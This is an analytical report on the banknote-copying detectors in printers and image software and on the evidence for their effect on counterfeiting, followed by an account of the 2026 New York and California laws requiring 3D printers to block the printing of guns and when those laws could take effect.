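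The arrangement also needed closed software. Most people use printer drivers and commercial image programs as supplied, and a company can sign a confidentiality agreement and ship a component that its own programmers cannot read. An open-source project publishes its code, so it cannot include a secret detector without withholding part of that code. The secrecy that central banks thought necessary therefore excluded open-source programs from the scheme.

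*Tracking dots in printers* argues that copier makers cooperated in the 1990s because they feared that governments would otherwise shut down or heavily regulate their industry. The fear is plausible, since a machine that anyone could use to print money would have been an obvious target. But the paper's evidence is mainly central bank and police documents, which cannot show what the companies privately expected. For the CDS, the timing suggests that legal pressure was not essential, because HP had installed a detector by 2002, two years before the ECB publicly called for a law. The ECB's call may have encouraged companies that joined later.

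Voluntary adoption left gaps. A Microsoft spokesman told the Associated Press in January 2004 that Windows did not contain the technology. A check in the operating system might have covered many programs, including open-source ones, but the central banks could not require one.

### Secrecy, privacy and speed

Officials defended the secrecy by saying that counterfeiters would try to defeat the detector if they knew how it worked. This is a reasonable argument for hiding the method, but a weaker one for hiding that a product contains a detector, because a counterfeiter finds that out the first time the program refuses a note. A published list of products with detectors would have told counterfeiters which ones to avoid, but a notice to buyers of Photoshop would have revealed much less. Gene Spafford, a security researcher at Purdue University, told the Associated Press that Adobe should have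 informed its customers prominently.

Spafford also wondered how closely the central banks had let Adobe study the component, and asked what else the code might be doing if it was not Adobe's. Without the source code, Adobe could test how the detector behaved on images but could not inspect it for hidden functions. No independent public audit has checked for them either. But Bruce Schneier, another prominent security expert, praised the technology.

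By March 2004, the central banks had already said that the system cannot track users. No published test contradicts this, but the public has had to take it largely on trust.

Network World's *No can scan* attributed slow loading in Photoshop CS to the program's check of every image for banknotes. Adobe said the delay was a fraction of a second, and Murdoch's timings support that estimate for ordinary pictures.

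The central banks' approved images help a designer who needs a standard picture of a note, if the issuing central bank offers one. They are less useful to someone like Sheldon, who already had permission and wanted to work on his own scans.

### The yellow dots

The privacy assurance covered the CDS, but the same group of central banks also used a system that does trace people. Many colour laser printers and copiers print a faint pattern of yellow dots, each less than a millimetre across, on every page. The EFF decoded the pattern from one line of printers in 2005. According to its *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*, the dots recorded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. The US Secret Service admitted that the tracking information was part of a deal with selected manufacturers to identify counterfeiters.

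The JBMA had proposed the arrangement as voluntary, and it seems to have begun in about 1993. Manufacturers sent the association their codes each year, and the association compiled them for the police. An investigator could scan a counterfeit note into a program called BITMAP, which identified the manufacturer of the machine that had printed it. The manufacturer then helped find the machine at no charge. By 1998 about 23 countries were receiving the program. The minutes of the Stockholm meeting include a request that the central banks contribute ¥500,000 to an upgrade, since the JBMA had previously paid all the costs.

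As with banknote detection, it helped that there were few manufacturers, the machines were closed, and the cost was small. The dots also suited manufacturers because they never block a job, so customers have no error message to complain about. This may be one reason the system went largely unnoticed for more than a decade. It was also easy to extend to other uses. *EFF research into hidden codes colour prints* (2005), from the European digital-rights group EDRi, reports that Dutch police admitted using the codes to trace individual printers through the chain of sellers. By 2007 Europol, the EU's police agency, was handling more tracing requests about other documents than about forged euros, according to *Tracking dots in printers*.

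Photoshop's customers had feared a similar expansion from banknotes to other kinds of image. The copier detector did expand to cheques and certificates. Outsiders cannot extend the CDS to other images, since only the central banks and Digimarc control its watermark.

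## Did banknote detection reduce counterfeiting?

Banknote detectors probably stop some people from copying notes at home, but it is not possible to tell how many from the official figures. Counterfeiting in the euro area and Canada has fallen far below its peak, although most of the fall came years after detectors had become common, and over the same period central banks redesigned their notes and trained shop staff to spot fakes. In the United States, the share of counterfeits made on home and office equipment rose from under 1% to more than half in the decade when detectors were spreading.

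### What the official figures count

Police and central banks divide counterfeits into passed notes, which have entered circulation, usually because a shop accepted them, and seized notes, which the police find before they circulate. The rate that central banks usually publish is the number of counterfeits found in circulation per million genuine notes.

This rate leaves out seized notes, which can outnumber the counterfeits found in circulation. According to Currency News, 453,000 counterfeit Bank of England notes came out of circulation in 2019, while police seized another 536,000 in bulk. Seizures were high because detectives had closed down a gang that was printing £20 notes on commercial offset presses, which transfer ink from a metal plate.

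The rate also depends on which genuine notes go into the calculation. The National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006), a study for the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, puts the US rate at 5 counterfeits per million notes in circulation in 2002. The U.S. Treasury's *The Use and Counterfeiting of United States Currency Abroad, Part 3* (2006), a report to Congress, gives 6.4 per million for notes that the Federal Reserve Banks processed in 2005. It also reports that commercial banks abroad find up to 100 per million. The figures differ partly because the Federal Reserve finds only about 20% of the counterfeits that reach the Secret Service after circulating. Shops, commercial banks and the police find the rest. Changes within one data series can therefore be informative, but comparing different series is risky.

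Some counterfeits never appear in the statistics. Anyone who hands one in loses its face value and may have to answer questions, and the National Research Council committee admitted that its own members would rather destroy a fake or keep it as a souvenir than call the authorities. Machines that read notes at the point of sale usually hand a rejected note back, and nobody counts the rejections. The Secret Service has estimated that the amount of counterfeit currency in circulation is up to five times what it recovers each year. According to the Treasury report, large pools of undetected counterfeits are unlikely because notes pass through banks so often.

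The central banks say the CDS does not track users, so refused jobs are also missing from the data. Those jobs include the attempts of people the detector deterred, who saw the dialog box and gave up.

### Counterfeiting rates since the 1990s

The US figures in the table come from the Treasury report, the Council and, for 2013, Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014). The latest euro figures come from the ECB's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) and ECB (2025), and the earlier ones from Delano's *554 000 counterfeit euro banknotes found in 2024*. The Canadian figures come from several central bank documents, including Bank of Canada (2025), and from the RCMP's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency*. The two British figures, from the Council and Currency News, are in different units, so they can't show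 a trend.

| Series | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s and 2020s |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: counterfeit $100 notes per million processed by the Federal Reserve | 60.5 (1996) | 20.6 (2004), 44.1 (2005) | – |
| US: value passed within the country | $39.2 million (1999) | $56.2 million (2005) | – |
| US: share from inkjet printers, laser printers and copiers | under 1% (1995) | 54% (2005) | over half (2013) |
| Euro: counterfeits per million genuine notes | – | 51 to 62 (2003–2008), 64 (2009) | 12 (2021), 18 (2024), 14 (2025) |
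| UK: counterfeits in circulation | – | 160 per million (estimate, 2005) | 453,000 notes (2019) |
| Canada: counterfeits passed | 21,200 (1992) | 287,088 (2006), 66,687 (2009) | 62,418 (2014), 16,445 (2015), 22,478 (2024), 42,204 (2025) |
| Canada: share from inkjet printers, laser printers and copiers, passed and seized | – | – | 99.7% (2014), 20% (2024), 36% (2025) |

The clearest fall in the US figures is for the $100 note, whose counterfeiting rate dropped by two thirds between 1996 and 2004. Detectors probably didn't cause this, because fake $100 notes came mainly from professional criminals with printing presses. A more likely cause is the redesign of the note in March 1996, the first significant change to US currency in nearly 70 years. In 2005 the rate more than doubled, mainly because of counterfeits in deposits from Peru, so a single source can change the overall rate substantially.

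Euro notes have carried the EURion circles from the start, so there is no earlier period without them to compare. The counterfeiting rate stayed above 50 per million until at least 2009, years after the CDS had reached millions of devices, and later fell to a low of 12. The ECB considers the numbers after the pandemic exceptionally low. In 2025 the rate was 14 per million, and the number of counterfeits withdrawn fell by 20% to 444,000. According to the ECB, most of the counterfeits had no security features or very poor imitations of them.

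The Canadian figures for the 2000s come closest to what a successful detector would produce. Between 1992 and 2006 the number of counterfeits passed rose more than thirteenfold while the number of genuine notes rose by 38%, so the rate rose about tenfold. But the rate was already falling by 2006. The Bank of Canada called the fall between 2004 and 2006 very encouraging, and its counterfeiting figures for 2009 were 77% below those for 2006. The timing fits the spread of the CDS, but it also fits the spread of training for cash handlers, which the Bank told the Council's committee had greatly reduced their acceptance of counterfeits.

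Canada's counterfeiting rate was 9 per million genuine notes in 2024, well below the Bank of Canada's target of 30. The number of counterfeits passed rose by 88% in 2025. If the number of genuine notes stayed about the same, the rate would be roughly 17 per million, still within the target. The 2025 police figures were provisional when the RCMP published them in February 2026.

### Casual and professional counterfeiters

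An average rate hides large differences between the people who make the notes. The Council's committee sorted them into five classes:

- Primitive counterfeiters alter notes by hand, for example by pasting on the numbers of a higher denomination.
- Hobbyists, whom the committee's second report calls opportunists, use a home computer, scanner and printer. They are typically young adults with a median age of perhaps 18, and they print a few notes at a time, usually $20s.
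- Petty criminals use much the same equipment but counterfeit repeatedly and invest in better materials.
- Professional criminals use offset presses, make large quantities and sell through criminal networks.
- State-sponsored counterfeiters use intaglio presses, which are the kind that print genuine notes and leave raised ink on the paper.

Detectors in copiers, printers and image programs are aimed mainly at hobbyists and petty criminals. Secret Service data for fiscal year 2005 give an idea of how much each class of counterfeiter contributed to the counterfeits passed in the United States.

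| Printing method | Main class | Value passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkjet | Hobbyists, petty criminals | $29.2 million | 52% |
| Laser printer or copier | Hobbyists, petty criminals | $2.2 million | 4% |
| Offset press in the United States | Professional criminals | $2.3 million | 4% |
| Offset press abroad | Professional criminals | $21.2 million | 38% |
| Intaglio press abroad | State-sponsored counterfeiters | $1.4 million | 2% |

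These shares are by value. Home printing probably made up a larger share of the number of notes, since hobbyists favour the $20 note while foreign counterfeiters favour the $100.

In Route Fifty's *Secret Service stays on the trail of funny money* (2006), a Secret Service official named Zahren said that notes made with digital equipment had gone from under 1% of the counterfeits caught to over 50% in a decade. The rise was mainly in the United States, and traditional printing was still much more common abroad. According to the Treasury, the Secret Service closed 29 illegal printing operations that used digital equipment in 1995, 19% of the total, and 598 in 2005, 98% of the total. Most must have been small, because digital equipment accounted for only 56% of the value passed. Much of the rest came from presses abroad, which the count of US operations leaves out.

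Home counterfeiting grew, so the detectors did not stop people from using home equipment to make counterfeits. But printers became cheaper and better over the same decade, and the growth might have been steeper without detectors.

### What the Council said about blocking devices

The Council's committee considered detectors as one of several ways to stop people from producing counterfeits. It had no doubt that they deter casual counterfeiting, but said that a determined hacker could defeat them and that technology "blocks" are "not a panacea". It also warned that a badly made detector could seriously interfere with the equipment. The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) repeats these judgements almost word for word.

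Hobbyists and petty criminals who counterfeit at home differ mainly in persistence. A hobbyist may give up when a device refuses the job, while a petty criminal has a reason to keep trying. The committee accordingly rated the CDS a strong deterrent to hobbyists and a weak one to petty criminals. People bypassed the detectors early on, and by 2006 the committee was warning that "hacks" were increasingly available online.

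This is the best expert assessment from the period, but the committee described its ratings as highly qualitative and gave no figures for how many people detectors had deterred. Its reasoning is still plausible, since someone who only wants a few fake $20s is unlikely to put much effort into getting round a refusal. The refusal message may also frighten people off by showing that somebody has anticipated what they are trying to do. The committee similarly suggested that publicising the Secret Service's conviction rate, which was above 90%, could reduce the temptation for young counterfeiters.

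### Notes that got through

People have continued to print counterfeit notes at home. Nextgov described a woman who pleaded guilty to making up to $20,000 in counterfeit notes over two years on a Hewlett-Packard printer. Her case shows that a counterfeiter could still use an HP printer despite the spread of detectors. It does not show that a detector failed, because HP may not have included the CDS in every model. In the same period, the US government recovered more than $88 million in counterfeit currency in a year, over half of it made on inkjet or laser printers.

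In Canada, the RCMP recorded 67,678 inkjet counterfeits in 2025, up from 9,591 in 2024. These counts combine passed and seized notes, so a few large seizures may explain much of the rise. Even so, counterfeiters printed tens of thousands of notes on inkjet machines more than 20 years after the central banks announced the CDS.

Neither example gives a failure rate, because nobody has recorded how many people tried to copy a note and were refused. A detector that stopped nine out of ten attempts could leave as many counterfeits as one that stopped one out of ten, if there were nine times as many attempts.

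### Too many changes at once

A before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of detectors because several other things changed at the same time, and the most troublesome is the design of the notes. Central banks usually add the marks that detectors recognise when they redesign a note, along with other obstacles for counterfeiters, such as colour-shifting ink. The United States issued redesigned $20 notes in 2003, $50 notes in 2004 and $10 notes in 2006. If counterfeits of one of these notes fell after its redesign, the fall could be due to the detector, the ink or both.

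Canada's switch from paper to polymer, a type of plastic, is another example. According to Central Banking's *Counterfeiting rate ‘extremely low’ for Canadian polymer notes*, the counterfeiting rate for polymer notes was 0.56 per million when they made up 75% of the notes in circulation. An inkjet printer using ordinary paper cannot reproduce the feel of plastic, whether or not the printer contains a detector.

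Shops also became better at catching fakes. After a publicity campaign for the new $20 note, 85% of the US public recognised its security features. Machine readers also became more common. Manufacturers told the Council's committee that even cheap ones caught 90% of domestic counterfeits, though this was in controlled experiments, according to the second report. Both changes make counterfeiting less profitable and would probably have reduced it even without banknote detection in printers. Cash use also fell sharply during the pandemic, which gave counterfeiters fewer chances to spend their notes.

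Better printers and scanners made counterfeiting easier. The National Research Council noted in its second report that a professional image-processing system cost about $1 million in 1981, while a far more powerful one cost less than $2,000 by 2007. It expected more opportunists to take up counterfeiting as equipment improved. Other measures against counterfeiting could make detectors look more effective than they are, and better equipment could make them look less effective. The size of each effect is unknown, so they may not cancel out.

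Recent Canadian data give an idea of how large these other effects can be. Between 2014 and 2015, the number of counterfeits made with inkjet printers, laser printers and copiers fell 73%, from 76,136 to 20,231. The CDS had been in use for over a decade, so its introduction cannot explain the fall. In 2025, home counterfeiting rose fivefold. Yearly changes of this size could hide even a large effect of the detectors.

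It is also hard to find a comparison group of people who had modern equipment without detectors, because software and printer companies sell the same products around the world. Around 2005 the Council's committee heard estimates of 5 counterfeits per million for the dollar, 65 for the euro, 160 for the pound and 1,000 for the Canadian dollar. The last figure may be too high, since a Bank of Canada chart comparing countries in those years has a scale that ends at 500. Even without Canada, the rates differ by a factor of more than 30, and detectors cannot explain a difference that large between places where people could buy the same image programs.

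The US $1 note, which has no EURion constellation, is another possible comparison, but a poor one because it is hardly worth counterfeiting. In 2005, its counterfeiting rate was 1.1 per million notes that the Federal Reserve processed, compared with 5.5 for the $20.

### What a credible test would need

A credible test would need yearly counts of home-printed counterfeits for each denomination and design, going back to before the first detectors, but the RCMP's breakdown by printing method starts only in 2014. The test would also need the share of printers and programs in each country that contained a detector each year, and most of that information is confidential under the agreements.

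With these data, a researcher could compare two similar notes, A and B, where the central bank added the mark to A several years before B. Write *A*₀ and *A*₁ for the number of home-printed counterfeits of A before and after that change, and *B*₀ and *B*₁ for the numbers of B in the same years. The effect of the mark would be

*R* = (*A*₁/*A*₀) / (*B*₁/*B*₀).

If counterfeits of A fall from 1,000 to 600 while those of B rise from 1,000 to 1,200, then *R* = 0.6/1.2 = 0.5, meaning that there are half as many counterfeits of A as there would be if A had followed B's trend. Changes that affect both notes equally, such as better printers or fewer cash payments, cancel out. But if A received other new features along with the mark, *R* measures their combined effect. And if counterfeiters who can't copy A switch to B, *B*₁ rises and the mark looks more effective than it is.

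The Council's second report took a different approach and modelled the flow of counterfeits from printer to bank. Write *ρ* for the value of counterfeits that people make in a year, *c* for the value that police seize before anyone spends it, and *s* for the fraction of attempts to spend a counterfeit that succeed. Someone holding a counterfeit in circulation tries to pass it on *θ* times a year, and banks remove circulating counterfeits at a rate *β*. New counterfeits then enter circulation at the rate *s*(*ρ* − *c*), and those already there leave at the rate *β* + (1 − *s*)*θ*. The amount in circulation, *y*, settles where the two flows balance:

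*y* = *s*(*ρ* − *c*) / (*β* + (1 − *s*)*θ*).

A detector reduces *ρ*, while better checks in shops reduce *s*. The committee compared two hypothetical security features. The first deters 10% of attempts to make a counterfeit and 90% of attempts to spend one, and the second does the reverse. With *θ* = 50, *β* = 10 and seizures in proportion to production, the second leaves about three times as much counterfeit money in circulation, although a simple score would rate the two equally. This is because shops can check a note every time it changes hands, while a printer checks it only once.

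A banknote detector resembles the second feature, so it should do less than an equally strong check at the till if the model is right. The till's advantage is probably smaller for home-printed notes, since the committee found that people rarely pass these more than once. The committee also warned against using the model to make policy because many of its values were unknown, including *ρ*, the one that detectors are supposed to change.

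An experiment would avoid some of these difficulties. Central banks could ask volunteers to copy a note under supervision, give half of them equipment with a detector, and count how many in each group made a copy that a shop might accept. The central banks already fund a Reprographic Research Center, where banknote printers and police test designs by trying to counterfeit them. The experiment would show how well a detector stops casual users, but not how many of them would otherwise have spent counterfeits.

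### The limit on any effect

The breakdown by printing method gives an upper limit on how much detectors can reduce counterfeiting. If every inkjet printer, laser printer and copier had refused every banknote in 2005, and nobody had switched to another method, the value of counterfeits passed within the United States would have been 56% lower. The real reduction must have been smaller, but its size can't be determined from these data. In Canada, the upper limit in 2025 was 36% of the counterfeits passed and seized, because offset presses produced 62%.

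Detectors probably do very little to stop professionals who print counterfeits on presses, because the presses have no detectors. Professionals do use scanners and image software to prepare their printing plates, so the CDS might hinder them at that stage, but they have the skill and motive to get around it, and they need to do so only once. The Council's second report concluded that no existing security feature significantly deterred professional or state-sponsored counterfeiters. The committee relied on the police to stop them, since large stockpiles of counterfeits are vulnerable to seizure. Foreign seizures of fake dollars had fallen from $350 million in 1995 to $20 million in 2005, and the committee credited the Secret Service's success in closing large operations, particularly in Colombia, and diplomatic pressure in Bulgaria.

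## What do the 3D-printer laws require, and when?

As of October 2026, neither New York nor California requires a 3D printer to refuse anything. Both states have passed a ban on selling printers without blocking technology, but New York's ban depends on a panel of experts and California's on a technical standard that does not yet exist. If officials take all the time the statutes allow, New York's ban would start in May 2029 and California's in July 2030 or later. Either ban may never take effect. Much of the press coverage gives other dates and penalties because it describes earlier versions of the California bill.

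### How many guns come from printers?

Lawmakers had poorer figures on printed guns than central banks have on counterfeit money. Canadian police sort counterfeits by printing method, but US federal figures do not separate printed guns from other ghost guns, such as those made from kits of parts without a printer. *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns* (Lieb, 2026) reports that the federal count of ghost guns that police recovered in crimes rose from about 1,600 in 2017 to nearly 27,500 in 2023.

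The count depends on how often police submit guns for tracing as well as on how many exist. If more departments learned to recognise ghost guns during those years, submissions would have risen even without more guns, though this is unlikely to explain the whole increase. States Newsroom's *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms* gives a total of about 92,700 suspected ghost guns from 2017 to 2023, linked to 1,692 homicide-related offences and 4,106 other violent ones. Those offences equal about 6% of the number of guns traced, so a gun in the count was not necessarily fired at anyone.

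The figures specifically about printed guns come from Everytown for Gun Safety, which sponsored the California bill. In a statement that the California Senate Judiciary Committee reprinted, the bill's author, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, cited Everytown's finding that recoveries of printed guns rose 1,000% between 2020 and 2024. Thubron's *California passes bill requiring gun-blocking software in 3D printers* adds that the data come from 20 cities.

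A rise of 1,000% means 11 times as many guns, but that could be an increase from 10 to 110 or from 1,000 to 11,000, and neither the statement nor Thubron's article gives the counts. Figures from 20 cities also can't be taken as national, and police may have been more likely to recognize a printed gun in 2024 than in 2020. The EFF, which opposed the bill, calls unlicensed gun-making with printers "rare, impractical, and already outlawed". Both sides could be right about the numbers, since gun printing could be rare and still be growing quickly.

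Some people do make guns with home printers. Everytown's letter to the committee describes a San Jose teenager with 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns, and a man on probation in Santa Clara County whose printer was still running when officers arrived. The man had 35 machine gun conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire continuously. A printer with a good detector might have stopped both people.

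Bauer-Kahan's own example is weaker. She cited a raid in Santa Rosa in which police seized three printers and 167 firearms, 150 of them with obliterated serial numbers. Printed gun frames normally have no serial numbers, so if her description is accurate, most of those guns probably came from factories.

### New York's rule

New York enacted its blocking requirement through the state budget. Fabbaloo's *Washington Bill Would Require Weapon-Blocking Software in 3D Printers* (2026) compared the proposals in Washington and New York in January 2026. The New York bill it described only created offences for making weapons with printers and distributing the files. The budget bill that became law on 27 May 2026 includes similar offences in Subpart A and the printer rule in Subpart B.

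Subpart A is already in force. The new crimes of making ghost guns and gun components with 3D printers took effect on 25 August, according to the New York State Assembly's *New Laws Taking Effect August 2026* (2026). The Assembly's bill text also makes it a misdemeanour to knowingly give a gun design file to anyone who lacks either a state gunsmith licence or a federal firearms licence. Exceptions include one for a sender who reasonably believes that the recipient will not use the file to break these rules. The original proposal made sharing and storing files a felony, according to the EFF, which counted the reduction as a partial win.

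The same subpart bans the sale of pistols that a user can easily convert into machine guns. The state is therefore trying to stop conversions both by keeping certain pistols out of shops and by requiring printers to block the conversion part. According to WXXI News' *Gun groups sue over NY law* (2026), the National Rifle Association and other groups have challenged the pistol ban in federal court in Buffalo. The suit does not challenge the printer rule, which would survive if a court struck down the pistol ban alone, because the budget act has a severability clause.

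Subpart B adds two sections to New York law. Section 837-aa of the Executive Law defines the terms and tells state agencies how to develop a standard. Section 396-eeee of the General Business Law bans the sale of printers without blocking technology.

New York law defines a "three-dimensional printer" as any machine that makes an object from a digital design by adding material, and any that makes "three-dimensional modifications" to an object by removing it. This includes computer-controlled mills, which cut parts out of solid blocks. The definition has no threshold for price or size and does not distinguish homes from factories, so a machine tool for an aircraft plant would need a detector just as a hobbyist's desktop printer would.

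The list of things the detector must catch is also broad and includes complete firearms, unfinished frames or receivers (the main body of a gun, which normally carries the serial number), any "major component" of a firearm, and conversion parts. The statute calls all the parts on this list "illegal firearm parts", although a licensed gunmaker can lawfully make many of them.

The statute requires the blocking technology to be "capable of ensuring" the hold on each job, but it sets no error rates for the detector and leaves performance standards to the later steps.

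The state's criminal justice division, its department of state and the State University of New York must convene a working group. The group must include experts in 3D printing, artificial intelligence and digital security, firearms regulation, public safety and consumer product safety. It must recommend types of blocking technology, minimum performance standards and safeguards against circumvention. The criminal justice division then writes the rules.

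A proviso suspends rule-making while the group finds the requirement "not technologically feasible". The statute does not define "feasible". It does not specify whether a detector that works but wrongly refuses many brackets would count, or whether the group may consider cost. It also sets no schedule for reviewing a negative finding, so such a finding could suspend the rule indefinitely without repealing it.

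The division is also allowed, but not required, to create the library of gun blueprints that detectors could use. According to the New York State Senate's copy of the section, the division would share the library with printer manufacturers, software vendors with demonstrated expertise, and experts in computational design or public safety. It would have to bar them from publishing the contents. Like the central banks, the state would rely partly on secrecy, although many of the files would already be circulating online.

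The sales ban applies to any person or company that sells or delivers a printer in the state, with no exception for used machines. The EFF warned that second-hand sellers would also be liable. Owners may keep and use the printers they already have.

The only exemption is for a buyer with both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the buyer must first ask the attorney general, who checks the licences and authorises the sale in writing. The section does not expressly allow officials to add other exemptions, so a hospital that makes surgical tools could not buy an unrestricted mill.

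The penalties are less clear than press reports suggest. States Newsroom describes a civil penalty of $5,000 per product, but the statute imposes it only on a "gun industry member", for each "qualified product" the member unlawfully sells. The definitions of both terms, as amended by the same subpart, cover businesses dealing in firearms, ammunition, accessories, gun parts and gun design files, and neither mentions printers. A court might read them broadly, but on their ordinary meaning a shop that sells printers and no guns would not owe the $5,000.

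The attorney general could still ask a court to stop such a shop's sales and order it to return the money, and anyone harmed by a violation could sue for damages. Subpart B does not make it a crime for an owner to disable the detector.

### California's rule

California's Assembly Bill 2047 became chapter 461 of the state's 2026 laws on 26 September. The final text, which GovBuddy reproduces, is 1,429 words long and leaves almost every technical question for others to decide.

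From July 2027 at the latest, the state's Department of Justice must check every three months whether ASTM International has published a standard for equipping 3D printers with firearm blocking technology. ASTM, formerly the American Society for Testing and Materials, is a private organisation that publishes technical standards for industry. A standard is not enough unless the department also determines that it shows that blocking is technologically feasible.

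If the department makes that finding, it has 24 months to publish guidance or regulations with minimum performance standards. It must consult stakeholders, and it may adopt ASTM's requirements, replace them with its own or use parts of another state's. One year after publication, selling a printer that does not meet the standards becomes illegal.

If ASTM has published no standard by 1 July 2029, the department no longer has to check for one. The law would remain in place, and nothing in it forbids the department from checking voluntarily. The law does not clearly address what happens if ASTM publishes a standard that fails to show feasibility. The quarterly checks would apparently continue, because the department is released from them only if there is no standard.

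New York must write rules once its working group has made recommendations, unless the group finds that the technology is infeasible. In California, nothing happens unless an outside body publishes a standard showing that the technology is feasible. New York's agencies choose the members of their group, whereas California has no control over ASTM. New York's process would also stop if the group never reported, because the deadline for rules runs from the day the state receives the recommendations.

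California's law also covers fewer machines and objects. It uses an existing definition of a 3D printer as a device that builds an object in layers from "a resin or similar material", which excludes mills and may exclude metal printers. The detector would have to catch firearms, as the Penal Code defines them, and machine gun conversion devices. The law omits the June draft's term "illegal firearm parts", so whether a frame on its own would count depends on the Penal Code sections that the law cites.

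The June draft exempted printers built for and sold exclusively to studios that make film and theatre props, which a seller could check. The final law instead exempts printers "used exclusively" for such props, so a seller would have to trust the buyer about how the machine will be used.

### What California dropped

The legislature amended the bill five times between May and August. The version the Assembly passed 58 to 19 had a full enforcement system with fixed dates, and the Senate's June draft kept most of it. The table compares these two versions with the final law, using Thubron for the Assembly's version, the committee's analysis for the June draft and GovBuddy for the final law.

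| | Assembly version | Draft of 15 June | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| State publishes standards | by 1 January 2028 | by 1 September 2028 | within 24 months of finding that an ASTM standard shows feasibility |
| Manufacturers attest that each model complies | by 1 July 2028 | by 1 March 2029 | only if the department chooses to require it |
| State publishes list of printers | by 1 September 2028 | by 1 June 2029 | no requirement |
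| Sales ban starts | 1 March 2029 | 1 December 2029 | one year after the state's guidance |
| Civil penalty per violation | up to $25,000 | up to $25,000 | none in the act |
| Crime of disabling the blocker | misdemeanour | misdemeanour | none |

The crime of disabling the blocker would have applied only to someone who did it to make firearms, or who sold modified printers to help others make them illegally. It would not have covered an owner who removed the blocker because it kept preventing them from printing brackets.

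The final law also drops the June draft's provisions on error rates and regular updates. It requires "minimum performance standards" but does not specify what they must measure. The department could still set error rates, and it could even require perfect detection, which the draft would not have allowed. The final law also omits the draft's definition of the detection program, although it still uses the term.

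Without the civil penalties, the final act makes non-compliant sales unlawful but sets no consequence for the seller. Enforcement would depend on other California law or on later legislation. The act still exempts people who share gun files solely to develop or test blocking technology from the state's civil liability for distributing them.

The final text also dropped exemptions for industry and for private resale of printers bought before the state published its list. Udinmwen (2026), in *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, reports that existing machines are exempt, but this is true only of keeping and using them. The final text bans any sale or "transfer for consideration" of a printer without compliant blocking technology, with no exception for used ones. The department could add one by regulation. Otherwise, the owner of a printer bought in 2026 might be unable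 to sell it lawfully in California once the ban starts.

These changes explain much of the confusion in the press. Lieb's article gave 2029 as the start date for a California mandate, which was correct for the Assembly's version in June. GovBuddy's summary, dated two days after the governor signed the bill, still describes certified algorithms, a public list, a 2029 sales ban and the new crime, but the bill's text further down the same page contains none of these. Lieb also wrote that the technology would compare each design with a digital library of gun parts. New York's law permits a library but does not require detectors to use one, and California's final law requires neither a library nor its use.

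### When the bans could start

The table assumes that every official body takes all the time it is allowed, but no more, and that ASTM publishes a suitable standard before July 2027. The signing dates and California's date of 1 July 2027 come from the sources, and the other dates are calculated from the periods in the statutes.

| Step | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Governor signs | 27 May 2026 | 26 September 2026 |
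| Process starts | working group convenes by 25 August 2026 | first check for an ASTM standard by 1 July 2027 |
| Experts report | by 25 August 2027 | standard already published (assumed) |
| State publishes rules | by 25 May 2028 | by 1 July 2029 |
| Sales ban starts | 25 May 2029 | 1 July 2030 |

Fabbaloo's *New York's New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* (2026) worked through New York's steps and also arrived at "maybe 2029".

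The law permits earlier dates than these because most of the periods are maximums. The only fixed wait in either state is the final year between the rules and the ban. New York had not issued rules by early October 2026, so its ban cannot start before October 2027. California's act should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for bills signed in 2026, so its ban could in theory start in January 2028. To meet either date, experts or standard-writers would have to finish within weeks the work for which the statutes allow years.

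Delays are more likely. Each month's delay in convening New York's working group could push the 2029 date back by a month. In California, ASTM could publish a standard just before the cut-off. If the department then made its finding on 1 July 2029 and took the full 24 months to produce its guidance, the ban would start on 1 July 2032 (again a calculated date).

There is no public sign that New York's group has met, although its deadline passed in August. It may have met anyway, because the statute does not require it to announce its meetings. As a result, nobody outside the state government can tell whether or when the one-year period for recommendations began.

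ASTM does not seem to have started either. Udinmwen reported on 9 October that California's main requirement cannot start until ASTM acts. ASTM has a suitable committee, F42, which has worked on standards for 3D printing since 2009. According to *ASTM F42/ISO TC 261 Meetings*, the committee has coordinated its work with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) since 2011.

CPSC's *Additive Manufacturing/3D Printing* lists the standards and drafts that the federal consumer-safety agency follows. Two concern particles and chemicals that printers emit, and one concerns a metal-printing process. None deals with blocking gun printing. The list covers only one agency's interests, but no ASTM project on the subject has turned up elsewhere.

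California's law does not require or pay ASTM to begin work. If F42's members come largely from industry, as is usual for standards committees, the companies the ban would affect could have a large say in whether it ever starts. The June draft gave them less influence because it let the Department of Justice write its own standards or adopt them from academics or any other outside body. The final law lets the department do so only after ASTM has acted.

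### Other states and the prosecutors' letter

Washington State considered a blocking rule, House Bill 2321, in January 2026. According to Fabbaloo, the bill would have required a printer's firmware and slicer to check files against a database of banned designs, which the state attorney general would maintain and update at least once a year. Printers would have accepted work only from authorised slicers. The bill did not require perfect detection, but it did require the blocking features to withstand "a user with significant technical skill". Sellers of printers without these features would have faced up to five years in prison and a $15,000 fine.

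The bill does not seem to have passed. Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, signed a different law in March. States Newsroom reports that it prohibits using 3D printers and computer-controlled mills to make certain firearms and conversion devices, and also targets the digital files. It regulates users and does not require the machines to block prohibited items.

Colorado took the same approach with HB26-1144, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May. The law bans using 3D printers and similar equipment to make firearms, unfinished gun parts, large-capacity magazines and rapid-fire devices. An early version raised fears that having gun files with intent to make or distribute the banned items could be a crime. According to Thubron, the enacted version focuses on people who knowingly produce guns or components that could work.

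Maine, New Jersey and Virginia also tightened their rules on ghost guns or design files in 2026, and a broader Minnesota bill failed. Everytown's count of the states that prohibit printed guns depends on the definition. States Newsroom reports the count as at least eight, plus the District of Columbia, while Lieb reports it as eleven that generally prohibit them. Only New York and California have passed laws aimed at making printers block gun parts.

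Everytown's *Printing Violence* calls on printer and software companies to develop detectors, and on lawmakers to make it "impossible to use a 3D printer to print a gun". Neither state's law goes that far. New York's, for example, requires only minimum performance standards and safeguards that reduce the risk of circumvention.

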